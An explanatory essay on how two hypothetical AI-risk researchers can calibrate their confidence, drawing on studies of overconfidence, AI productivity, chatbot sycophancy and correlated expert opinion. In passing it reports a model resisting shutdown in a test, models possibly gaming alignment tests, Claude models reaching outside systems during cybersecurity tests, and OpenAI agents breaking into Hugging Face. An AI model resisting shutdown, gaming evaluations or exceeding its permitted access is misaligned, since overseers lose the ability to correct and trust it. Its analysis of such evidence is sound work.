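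Some of the half-informed readers then received the other half of the arguments. The researchers' prediction that these readers would keep their first impressions was partly wrong. About a third changed their recommendation, average confidence fell from 71 to 67, and the group ended up favoring a merger about as often as those who had seen everything at once.

The school's dilemma has no right answer, so the experiment could measure confidence but not accuracy. It also varied two things at once, because the people given fewer arguments heard only one side. It would be hard to get the same result by removing arguments evenly from both sides, and hearing only one side probably matters more than having fewer facts.

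That suggests an explanation that would also cover the other experiments. People seem to judge how much they know by how well the facts they have fit together. They don't notice when a fact is missing, and the story is often more coherent without it. Each installment let Oskamp's judges build a fuller picture of the patient, which is more convincing whether or not it is right. None of these researchers tested the explanation directly, but a simple calculation shows how large the effect could be.

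Suppose half the published findings on Ruth's claim support it and half oppose it, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. The newsletters and colleagues she relies on pass along four supporting findings for every opposing one, so after ten findings she has seen eight for and two against. If she treats these as a fair and independent sample, the net six supporting findings multiply her odds by 2⁶, or 64, which takes her from 50% to over 98%. After twenty findings, her odds are 4,096 to 1. She has read twice as much and moved further from the 50% that the full evidence supports. She could correct the error by accounting for how her sources select findings, since they would produce the same eight-to-two split from a balanced literature. Martin, who mostly hears about safety tests that his company's models passed, needs the same correction in the other direction.

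### Working with AI every day

Martin works directly with AI systems, which gives him facts that nobody has selected for him, so he might answer that he does not depend on newsletters. But his memory of how the work went may be inaccurate, and researchers have compared such impressions with measurements.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmers could use AI. The programmers forecast beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.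 Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

Those figures describe the tools of early 2025, so they don't show AI's current effect on programming. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The original group took 18% less time with AI and the new group 4% less, though both results are consistent with no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some of the keenest users didn't take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did withheld some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. Pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour. METR thinks programmers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but could not tell how much more.

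As measurement became harder, METR turned to asking people. Its survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, asked about speed and value separately, because someone may use AI to quickly make a chart that isn't worth making. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI.

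These figures are also open to doubt. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. That knowledge may have made them more accurate, but METR concedes that it may instead have made them too skeptical, or that their work may differ from that of the other groups.

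More experience with AI doesn't automatically correct these impressions. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 people on short tasks, such as editing a sentence or naming an Olympic medalist. One group predicted that AI would save an average of 55.7 seconds per task. Among people who did the tasks, it saved 7.5 seconds, and on the easiest tasks it made them slower, mostly because typing a request took so long. In another of the experiments, people assigned to do two tasks with AI later overestimated its speed more, and chose it more often, than people assigned to do two tasks alone. This was one session of trivial tasks, so it shows little about the effects of years of professional use.

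Mistaken impressions of speed can bias a researcher toward either side of the argument about AI risk. A researcher who feels three times faster may conclude that AI is about to take over AI research and become more alarmed than the evidence warrants. Another who remembers only the 2025 slowdown may keep dismissing AI's abilities long after the tools have changed.

### Better scores and the same overestimate

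Help from AI can also make it harder for people to judge how well they have done. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. In their second study, 245 people used ChatGPT, running a 2024 model, and 207 worked alone. On average, the ChatGPT users got 13.3 problems right and thought they had got 17.1. The people working alone got 9.7 right and thought they had got 13.6.

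The second study, which had its own comparison group, found that AI raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount. Both groups overestimated their scores by almost four problems. Reports of this research often suggest instead that AI made people overconfident, and *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of the subject, describes the gap between confidence and accuracy as widening with AI. The first study gives that reading some support, because its 246 AI users showed more bias than an earlier sample of people who had worked alone.

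The AI users' confidence was a poor guide to which of their answers were right. On a scale of 0 to 100, it averaged 86 for correct answers and 83 for wrong ones. Forecasters call this poor discrimination, and people working alone did hardly better. AI users who rated their technical knowledge of AI highly overestimated their scores slightly more than others did. The correlation is weak, but it gives AI researchers no reason to think they are exempt from overconfidence.

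Koch cites two further findings that matter to anyone who studies a subject by asking a chatbot. In an experiment with 301 people, longer explanations from an AI made them more confident in its answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In another experiment, people's confidence in their own judgment moved toward the confidence the AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was no longer involved.

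### Assistants that agree

Chatbots also tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they agree with users too much. This is partly because they are trained on human ratings, and people rate agreeable answers highly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model about a personal conflict left users more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends.

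*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political beliefs, with 3,285 people, four models and topics such as gun control. People stated their position and how certain they were of it before they talked to a chatbot (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one made them less so. People still preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased.

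Rathje and colleagues traced people's added certainty to the one-sided facts the chatbot supplied, while its flattery mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. An agreeable assistant therefore affects its user in roughly the same way that half an article affected readers in the school experiment. Because the results concern political attitudes, where there is often no correct answer, they cannot show how much of the added certainty was mistaken.

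A chatbot's agreement can also be worthless as evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that someone is likely to get an affirming answer whether they ask if movies are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. If an assistant would endorse Ruth's view as readily when she is wrong as when she is right, its endorsement should not make her more confident.

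### Recording confidence before and after

The most direct check is to copy Oskamp's method. The researcher answers a set of questions before a period of study and a new set afterward, giving a probability that each answer is correct. The questions need known answers, so they cannot be about catastrophe itself.

Ruth plans to spend a month reading about safety training. A colleague writes 40 yes-or-no questions about published experiments that are not on her reading list, and splits them at random into two sets of 20. Before the month begins, Ruth answers the first set, is 65% confident in every answer and gets 12 right. Afterward she answers the second set, is 80% confident in every answer and gets 13 right. Her Brier score has worsened slightly, from about 0.24 to 0.25. She may know a little more, but her confidence has grown by 15 percentage points and her accuracy by only 5.

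Twenty questions are far too few to measure what she learned. Reliably distinguishing 60% accuracy from 70% would take about 350 questions in each set. The jump in her confidence is much easier to see, and she has reason to distrust it if she can't point to a matching improvement in accuracy. Oskamp's study shows that this method can reveal a gap between confidence and accuracy, but not that people who see the gap become more accurate.

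Martin can apply the same idea to his daily work. He lists next month's tasks and writes down how long he expects each to take with AI and without it. He then flips a coin for each task to decide whether to use AI, and times himself. He has to finish the list before the first flip and keep to it. Otherwise he will leave out the tasks he would hate to do without AI, as the programmers in METR's second trial did, and his figures will be as hard to interpret as theirs.

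### Writing the mechanism out

For the next check, the researcher rates their understanding of a claim from 1 to 7, closes every document and chat window, and writes down how the outcome would happen, with a cause for each step. They mark every place where they had to write "somehow", then rate their understanding again.

Martin gives himself a 6 for his belief that current training methods will keep AI under control. He writes that people and automatic tests reward good behavior, the rewards adjust the model, and the model therefore behaves well after release. He gets stuck on "therefore" because he can't explain why behavior rewarded in tests would carry over to situations the tests didn't cover, and he lowers his rating to 4. Ruth can describe how a model might learn a goal that nobody intended, but she can't explain how it would keep acting for 30 days while its developer controlled the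 computers it ran on.

Their next step should depend on the basis for their confidence. Most people can't explain why a zipper closes, but they are rightly sure that it will. If Martin's 99% came from a long record of models behaving well, the gap in his explanation gives him little reason to lower it, and he should examine the record instead. If it came from a feeling that he understood the training, he has lost much of his reason for it. The whole field may share the gap. Rozenblit and Keil could give people an expert's explanation of a zipper, but no expert can yet fully explain to Ruth or Martin how training shapes a model.

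The exercise can become a list of reasons to believe something, which is easy to write and reveals very little. One safeguard is to derive a prediction from the mechanism. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends that scientists uncover false understanding by building formal models and by preregistration, which means publishing their predictions and methods before they collect data. One person can preregister on a small scale by writing down what the mechanism implies about the next experiment before reading its results.

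### Listing what one has not read

Missing facts are easy to overlook, so the researcher has to look for them. They can list the relevant studies, critics and kinds of evidence they haven't examined, and note which way each would probably point. If nearly all of them point away from the researcher's own view, the reading so far has been lopsided. The researcher then reads a few of those and records whether their probability for the claim changes.

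Martin's list has eight items, and he expects to disagree with six of them. He rolls a die to pick two of the six, so that he won't just choose the weakest. After he reads them, his probability rises from 1% to 4%. Since two papers changed it that much, he should read the other four before he tells anyone that he is 99% sure.

The evidence for this check is indirect. Gehlbach and colleagues found that people changed their minds when they received the missing arguments, but did not test whether listing unread material has the same effect. People also can't list work they have never heard of. Ruth and Martin can get around this by writing lists for each other, because each knows the literature that the other has skipped. But a list of unread work can always grow, so someone who wants to avoid a conclusion can keep postponing it. Deciding in advance how many items to read helps.

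### Asking an assistant for the opposing case

An AI assistant can supply some of those missing arguments in minutes, provided nothing in its input reveals which answer the researcher wants. The researcher turns off the assistant's memory of past conversations, starts a new conversation, and asks in neutral words for the strongest case that the claim is false. In a separate conversation, they ask for the strongest case that it is true. They read both and check the facts that matter most.

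Ruth first asks the assistant, "I'm worried that we will lose control of AI. What would a skeptic say?" Because she has stated her worry, the assistant may give her a weak skeptical argument and then reassure her that the worry is reasonable. On her second attempt, she quotes the claim that she and Martin wrote, including its dates and 30-day limit, and asks for the best case against it. She also asks in one conversation whether the claim is likely to be true and in another whether it is likely to be false. If both answers are yes, she ignores the assistant's verdict and keeps only the arguments she can check.

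Psychologists have tested the technique of considering the opposite, but using a chatbot for it is newer and can go wrong. The chatbot may guess the user's opinion from the phrasing. It can write a persuasive case for almost anything, so a good case from it is not evidence. It may invent facts, and a long, fluent answer can leave readers more confident without leaving them better informed. The chatbot's maker also has a commercial interest in how dangerous people believe AI to be. Ruth should write down her probability before she opens the conversation and again after she has checked the facts. If it changed before she had checked anything, the chatbot's prose was probably the cause.

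## Counting how many independent sources a belief rests on

Another reason for Ruth's 90% is that nearly everyone she works with agrees with her. She began her two years of reading when she joined an AI safety group. Martin's coworkers at the AI company he joined five years ago tell him the opposite. Agreement can be strong evidence, because ten people who study a question separately are unlikely to all make the same mistake by chance. But people who work together seldom reach their views separately, so the tenth colleague to agree may add almost no evidence.

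### How ten opinions can count as two

Colleagues tend to read the same things. If a single report convinced eight people in Ruth's group, a flaw in it would mislead all eight.

Ruth's colleagues also rely on each other. Suppose one colleague tests some models and concludes that control will fail. A second trusts her and tells Ruth "I think control will fail", without mentioning that he got the idea from her. A third hears it from both of them and repeats it to Ruth. Ruth has now heard three people give what sounds like their own judgment, but only one of them examined anything. Nobody has lied, and deferring to a specialist is often sensible. Ruth has also told so many colleagues "90%" that she may be hearing some of her own opinion back.

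A standard formula shows how much this overlap matters. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity and their errors are about equally large. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, so that r is 0 if one person's error reveals nothing about another's, and 1 if everyone makes the same error. The average of their estimates is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

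n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from equating two variances, or average squared errors. If each person's error has variance v, the average of n estimates whose errors correlate at r has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates has variance v/m. Solving for m gives n/(1 + (n − 1)r). For ten colleagues whose errors correlate at 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so they count as about 1.8 independent people.

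| Correlation between errors | 10 people count as | 100 people count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A group of any size counts as at most 1/r independent people, which is two when r is 0.5. Ruth gains much more by asking people from elsewhere than by asking more colleagues. If she replaces five of the ten colleagues with five people from elsewhere, whose errors correlate with each other at 0.5 but not with her colleagues' errors, the ten count as 3.3 independent people.

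Treating colleagues as independent when they aren't can make a large difference. Suppose one colleague's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2. If Ruth starts at 50% and treats ten colleagues as independent, she multiplies her odds by 2 ten times and ends up at 99.9%. If the ten provide only as much evidence as 1.8 independent colleagues, she should end up at about 78%.

Nobody can measure r for beliefs about catastrophe, because that would require knowing the right answers. Ruth could roughly estimate it by checking how often her colleagues' short-term forecasts all miss in the same direction. Otherwise she has to guess, and ten people count as about five independent sources if r is 0.1 but fewer than two if it is 0.5.

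Some surveys try to reduce the overlap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in three anonymous rounds. They could see one another's ratings and reasons and then revise their own. Anonymity makes people less likely to follow a famous name or the majority, but it cannot remove the influence of what they had all read beforehand.

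The panel gave an average probability of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments added no new safeguards. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The 95% confidence interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the study measured the beliefs of experts like these. If the experts share a mistake, the best estimate could lie well outside that interval, and surveying more of them would narrow it without correcting the mistake. Saeri and colleagues note that the figures summarize beliefs, not real-world frequencies.

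### How people sort themselves into camps

Even colleagues who never discussed AI risk might agree about it because of who chose to work there. People who worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety, and people who don't are more likely to stay out of it or to build AI. But some people join AI companies because they are worried and hope to make the technology safer.

A hypothetical example shows how much self-selection can raise the share of worried people in AI safety groups. Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments about AI risk and half end up worried. One in five of the worried people joins a safety group, compared with one in fifty of the others. The groups then have 100 worried members and 10 unworried ones, so 91% are worried. If only 200 of the 1,000 had ended up worried, the figure would still be 71%. When a newcomer finds that nearly everyone in a group is worried, that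 agreement is therefore better evidence of who chooses to join than of how risky AI is.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts whose answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Experts in the first cluster expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own, and tended to think that we can always turn it off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those in the second expected advanced AI to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

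Respondents' views varied with their jobs. They rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. On the claim that we can always turn off AI that behaves badly, safety researchers averaged 1.3, academics 2.9 and people in industry 2.7. On the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, the same groups averaged 1.6, 3.3 and 3.6, respectively.

The two camps are less distinct than their names suggest. Field identified them from correlations between answers, some of them fairly weak, so many respondents probably hold a mixture of the two views. Across all groups, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The survey went to 1,090 people by email, and only about 10% responded, perhaps mainly those already interested in safety. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and most came from a single fellowship program, which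 also funded the survey. If their errors correlate at 0.5, these ten people again provide only as much evidence as 1.8 independent sources.

The AI company Anthropic found a larger gap between its own staff and the public. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults answered in August 2026, and the public figure was 44% in a second poll in September.

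Anthropic staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought AI could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But about 90% of staff expected AI to do such research on its own by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. TecnoAndroid argues that if inside access explained this gap, the groups should also have disagreed about the present. That is a fair point, but staff may know more about how fast AI is improving and still rate today's systems as the public does.

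Experience with AI seems to explain at most part of the gap. The surveys listed eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Among Americans, 28% of those who had never used AI tools expected AI to manage at least seven of the tasks by 2030, compared with 56% of those who regularly used AI at work. Among Anthropic's staff, 96% did. Using AI may teach people what it can do, but people who expect a lot from it are also more likely to use it and to apply for jobs at Anthropic. Anthropic also sells AI, so the company benefits if people have high expectations of the technology.

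None of this shows which group is right. If errors within each group were correlated at 0.5, the 1,334 employees would count as about two independent people, and so would the 10,980 members of the public, many of whom follow the same news. Also, the question was about what AI will be able to do, and a person can expect great discoveries from AI without expecting it to escape control.

### Could the experts agree because the evidence is good?

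Ruth could object that her colleagues agree because they have all looked at good evidence. Astronomers agree that the Earth orbits the sun, and it would be silly to discount their view because they went to similar universities. She would be right that agreement isn't suspicious in itself. The r in the formula is the correlation between people's errors, not their opinions, and people who agree because they are right have no shared error. Selection can also be harmless. If sound arguments convince people that AI is dangerous and they then join safety groups, the agreement inside the groups ultimately comes from those arguments.

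But good evidence still counts only once. If Ruth and nine other people have read about the same excellent experiment, their agreement rests on that one experiment, and the other nine readers mainly protect her against misreading it. Martin's colleagues could make the same reply, and the evidence cannot favor both sides. Anyone can check astronomers' predictions by watching for the eclipses, but nobody has a comparable way to check a forecast about controlling AI systems that don't exist yet.

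Field's survey offers a little evidence about whether knowledge explains the disagreement. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of the idea or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think the risks overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Field suggests that some skeptics may not know the research, but the correlation could also arise because worried people seek the research out. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, so each camp can attribute the other's view to ignorance.

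Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor human extinction. People's views hardly changed, whichever text they read. If missing information were the main cause of skepticism, the warnings should have had some effect. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the questions that followed.

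### "You only believe that because you work there"

Suppose Martin tells Ruth that she believes AI control will fail only because she joined a safety group. He may be right about the cause, but philosophers disagree about whether that gives her a reason to doubt the belief.

White's *You just believe that because* (2010) begins with someone who believes that a friend's baby is a boy because they remember that his name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and justifies it. Joining a safety group may have caused Ruth's belief, but taking a job there is not evidence about AI.

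The best-known example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose in 1961 to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept the distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is. Harvard graduates tended to reject it, though they knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and was disturbed that his choice of school seemed to be the reason.

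White doubts that such a discovery raises any new problem. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) explains White's argument that if anything should bother Cohen, it is that equally able people disagree, not that Cohen might have been one of them. White also rejects the demand that Cohen support the belief independently of the reasoning behind it, because hardly any belief could meet that demand. On this view, Martin's remark shows only that capable people at AI companies disagree with Ruth, which she already knew. How much that disagreement should change her probability is a separate question.

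Vavova replies that a belief can have a worrying cause even if nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same belief, they would all have reason to doubt it. If Ruth and Martin both relied on a faulty test of AI models, their agreement about the result would not make it reliable.

To show when the cause of a belief should worry someone, Vavova imagines an experiment. You watch a video, read some data on pet therapy for ill elderly people, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that made them misread the data, but they won't say whether you were one of them. You now know there is about a 50% chance that something distorted your judgment, which is very different from knowing that distortion is possible, as it always is. It would be absurd to conclude that you didn't see the cues because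 pet therapy clearly works.

Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't rely on the belief or the arguments for it. They don't have to prove that they are reliable before keeping the belief. Cohen, who studied at Oxford, considered Oxford and Harvard equally good places to learn philosophy, yet they led their students to opposite conclusions. At least one was misleading its students, and Cohen had no independent reason to think it was Harvard rather than Oxford, so he should have become less confident. The case would have been different if he had known that Harvard's leading philosopher was mesmerizing and Oxford's was a bore, because Harvard students would then have been more likely to be swayed by a teacher's charisma.

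Suppose that Ruth also had an offer from Martin's company, thought she would learn equally well in either place, and chose the safety group because it was closer to home. She is then in Cohen's position and should lower her confidence. She would be justified in keeping more of it if she had independent reason to trust her group's judgment, for example because it pays outsiders to attack its work and the company does not. But she must hold both groups to the same standard, so she can't dismiss the company's staff because their pay depends on selling AI if her own group's funding depends on donors who fear it. Martin needs to examine his five years at the company in the same way.

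Vavova gives no general rule for how much to revise. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* examines one possibility, which is to treat one's own reasoning as an instrument with a certain reliability, like a thermometer. Ruth was at 60% before she joined and is now at 90%, so her odds have risen from 1.5 to 9, a factor of six. That change is justified only if her time in the group would lead her to the right conclusion six times out of seven, whichever conclusion is right. If it is no better than a coin flip, she should go back to 60%, not to 50%. Suppose Martin was at 20% when he joined his company and is now at 4%. His odds have fallen by the same factor, so his time there must be just as reliable to justify the change, but two workplaces that always lead people to opposite conclusions can't both be right six times out of seven.

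The calculation is useful, but its theoretical basis is disputed. Before Ruth joined, she would not have thought that her future state of mind affected what a given set of papers shows about AI. That makes it hard to explain, using standard probability theory, why doubts about her state of mind should change her estimate now. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that the thermometer approach cannot solve this problem if the doubt is about what it is rational to conclude from the evidence.

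Ruth might find a stronger defense in Schoenfield's *Permission to Believe* (2014), which argues for permissivism, the view that the same evidence can sometimes make more than one conclusion rational. Experts who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, for instance, may just be weighing the evidence by different but equally reasonable standards. If the evidence about AI control is like this, Ruth's group and Martin's company may each have taught a reasonable way to weigh it. Learning where she got her standards would then give Ruth no reason to think her belief irrational.

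Schoenfield imagines a perfectly rational man who sits alone in a cave, influenced by nobody, and considers whether God exists. If the evidence permits either answer and he sets aside his own reasoning, he has no grounds to expect that the answer he reaches will be true. A rule that demanded such grounds would forbid him to believe either answer, even in these ideal conditions. Schoenfield therefore rejects the rule and holds that the cause of a belief should worry people only if it suggests that they reasoned irrationally.

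This defense is weaker for views that people adopt as adults. Beliefs from childhood have usually shaped the rest of a person's thinking, whereas a belief picked up in graduate school may conflict with standards the person already had. Schoenfield is therefore less sure that Cohen can reasonably keep the belief. Ruth and Martin also formed their views as adults. Ruth can check for a conflict by comparing how she reasons about AI with how she reasons about other subjects. If she distrusts long chains of speculation in economics but accepts them about AI, she may have adopted her group's conclusion without good reason by her own standards. Martin has the same problem if he wants controlled trials for a new drug but is satisfied that AI is controllable because nothing has gone wrong so far.

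Schoenfield also discusses a student with no opinion on Cohen's question who receives an offer from Oxford and knows that studying there will lead to accepting the distinction. It would be crazy for the student to accept the distinction on opening the letter. In Schoenfield's view, this is because Oxford will change the student's standards. If it would only supply more evidence, the student could trust the better-informed future self and adopt the belief at once. Ruth can ask whether she would have had a good reason to say 90% on the day she accepted her job if she had known then that she would be at 90% within two years. If not, she must think the group changed how she judges evidence as well as how much of it she has.

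Vavova's account is the most useful of the three for someone who wants to be accurate. Schoenfield's defense shows at most that Ruth's belief is rational, not that it tracks the truth.

### Tracing each source to its origin

To count independent sources, the researcher lists every person and publication they would cite for a belief and finds out where each one's claim came from. They ask the people on the list what convinced them and whether they checked it themselves. The researcher then counts sources that trace back to the same origin as one.

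| Ruth's sources | Where the view came from | New origins |
|---|---|---|
| Four colleagues | A report about a model that resisted being shut down in a test | 1 |
| Two newsletters | The same report | 0 |
| Her manager | A popular book on AI risk | 1 |
| A podcast | An interview with the book's author | 0 |
| A junior colleague | Ruth | 0 |
| An engineer at another organization | Her own tests of a different model | 1 |

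The ten sources come from three origins, and even these may not be independent. If the book's author and the engineer learned from the same teachers as the people who wrote the report, and the three origins' errors correlate at 0.3, they count as about 1.9 independent sources. But Ruth should not cross out someone who tested a claim before accepting it. If one of the four colleagues had repeated the shutdown test and got the same result, that would be new evidence, even though the idea came from the report.

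Next, she imagines that she had met the other camp first, spending two years at Martin's company before reading her group's papers, and writes down the probability she thinks she would give now. If it is 40%, much of her 90% probably depends on the order in which she met people and ideas.

People are bad at imagining how their lives could have gone differently, so Ruth should also ask researchers who have switched camps what changed their minds. As a group, readers in the school merger experiment recovered from hearing one side first, but they had spent only a few minutes reading about an unfamiliar school. Someone who has spent years in a camp also has friends there and a reputation to protect.

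The case for this check comes from arithmetic and philosophical argument, not from trials showing that it makes people more accurate. People forget where they first heard an idea, so a colleague who sincerely says "I worked it out myself" may be wrong. The count also doesn't measure the quality of the sources, and one careful experiment can outweigh a dozen independent guesses. Ruth should trace the sources for Martin's view as strictly as her own. If she cuts her own ten sources to three but counts eight of his coworkers separately when they all rely on the same company test results, she will give his side too much weight.

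## Testing whether the evidence would look different if the belief were false

Ruth has traced her ten sources to three origins. One is a report about a model that resisted shutdown in a test, and she has never asked how strongly that result supports her belief. Even a well-run experiment can provide almost no evidence for a belief if it would probably have produced the same result had the belief been false.

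To check each piece of evidence for sensitivity, the researcher estimates how probable it would be if the belief were true and how probable it would be if the belief were false. They divide the first probability by the second to get the likelihood ratio, then multiply their odds on the belief (the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false) by that ratio.

### Two common kinds of evidence

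Suppose Martin thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is safe, then watches it behave well throughout a safety test. He thinks a safe model would do this with probability 0.95, since even a safe model sometimes blunders. He thinks an unsafe model would do it with probability 0.85, because many harmful tendencies appear only in unusual situations. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.12, which raises his estimate that the model is safe from 50% to about 53%.

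Ruth starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that another model is dangerous. She then reads that it misbehaved in a contrived test that gave it strong reasons to break the rules. She puts the probability of this misbehavior at 0.9 if the model is dangerous and 0.7 if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.29, which raises her estimate to about 56%. Both observations only slightly support the beliefs that Ruth and Martin cite them for.

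The hard part is estimating how likely the observation would be if the belief were false. To do this, Martin has to consider how the model was trained. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the tests of alignment. If it has, unsafe models will pass more often, so a pass will be weaker evidence that a model is safe.

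Ruth has to consider how the researchers chose which result to report. Suppose a safe model misbehaves in 10% of contrived situations and a dangerous one in 17.5%. If the researchers had tried a single situation, misbehavior would be 1.75 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. But if they tried 12 and reported only that the model misbehaved in at least one, the probability of that report would be about 0.72 for a safe model and 0.90 for a dangerous one, a ratio of only about 1.25. Ruth would learn more if they reported the results of all 12.

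These numbers are guesses, so it helps to try several. If Martin thinks an unsafe model would pass with probability 0.6, the same good behavior moves him to 61%, but if he thinks the probability is 0.95, he should stay at 50%. When a belief depends on one such guess, the researcher should look for data on that guess.

### What the opposite result would have meant

The same estimates also show how Ruth and Martin should have reacted if the tests had gone the other way.

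| Observation | Claim | Probability if true | Probability if false | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good behavior in the safety test | The model is safe | 0.95 | 0.85 | 53% |
| Bad behavior in the safety test | The model is safe | 0.05 | 0.15 | 25% |
| Bad behavior in the contrived test | The model is dangerous | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |
| Good behavior in the contrived test | The model is dangerous | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% |

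Martin should gain about 3 points if the model passes and lose 25 if it fails. The loss is larger because he expected a pass. Averaging over safe and unsafe models, he thought a pass was 90% likely, and a 90% chance of gaining 2.8 points balances a 10% chance of losing 25.

The two sides always balance. If H is the belief and E the observation, then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

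Under a rule called conservation of expected evidence, a person's confidence in a belief today should equal the average of the confidence levels they might have after seeing a test's result, weighted by how likely each result is. If one result would raise their confidence, another must lower it, so they can't expect a test to raise it on average. A researcher who knows in advance that they will be more confident whatever happens will misread at least one of the results.

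The rule also applies to missing evidence. METR (2026) lists "noteworthy absences of evidence" among the things it considers in its June progress report. An absence counts for more when someone would probably have noticed the thing if it were there.

An Anthropic case shows why the quality of the search matters. In July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained access to other organizations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search behind this disclosure covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some others in which Claude had internet access. Staff found a fourth incident in those, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

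Suppose someone thought, before the search, that there was a 50% chance that another incident had occurred. If the search would miss such an incident 25% of the time, finding nothing new should lower that estimate to 20%. If it would miss one only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 5%. The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is a reason to trust it, but this doesn't show how well it would detect an incident unlike those four.

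### When every result confirms the belief

Ruth reads a model's bad behavior as proof of danger and its good behavior as proof that it is hiding something. Martin reads good behavior as proof of safety and blames bad behavior on a badly designed test. Both can follow the news for a year without having to lower their confidence.

Ruth can count either misbehavior or good behavior in a given test as evidence that a model is dangerous, but not both. If a dangerous model is more likely than a safe one to misbehave, it must be less likely to behave well. Martin can call misbehavior meaningless only if he thinks safe and dangerous models are equally likely to misbehave, in which case good behavior is meaningless too.

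In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and people have read the incident in opposite ways. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. In his view, the main thing missing was agents that saw humans as obstacles and wanted full control. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though it adds that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own.

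Neither reading is an error in itself. A person can test their reading by asking what they would have concluded if the agents had stayed within the rules. If Ruth would have thought they were biding their time, she can't have learned much from the break-in. Breakthrough Journal describes a similar split over AI companies' warnings. Some people take them as proof that the danger is real, and others as a cover for spending less on computing.

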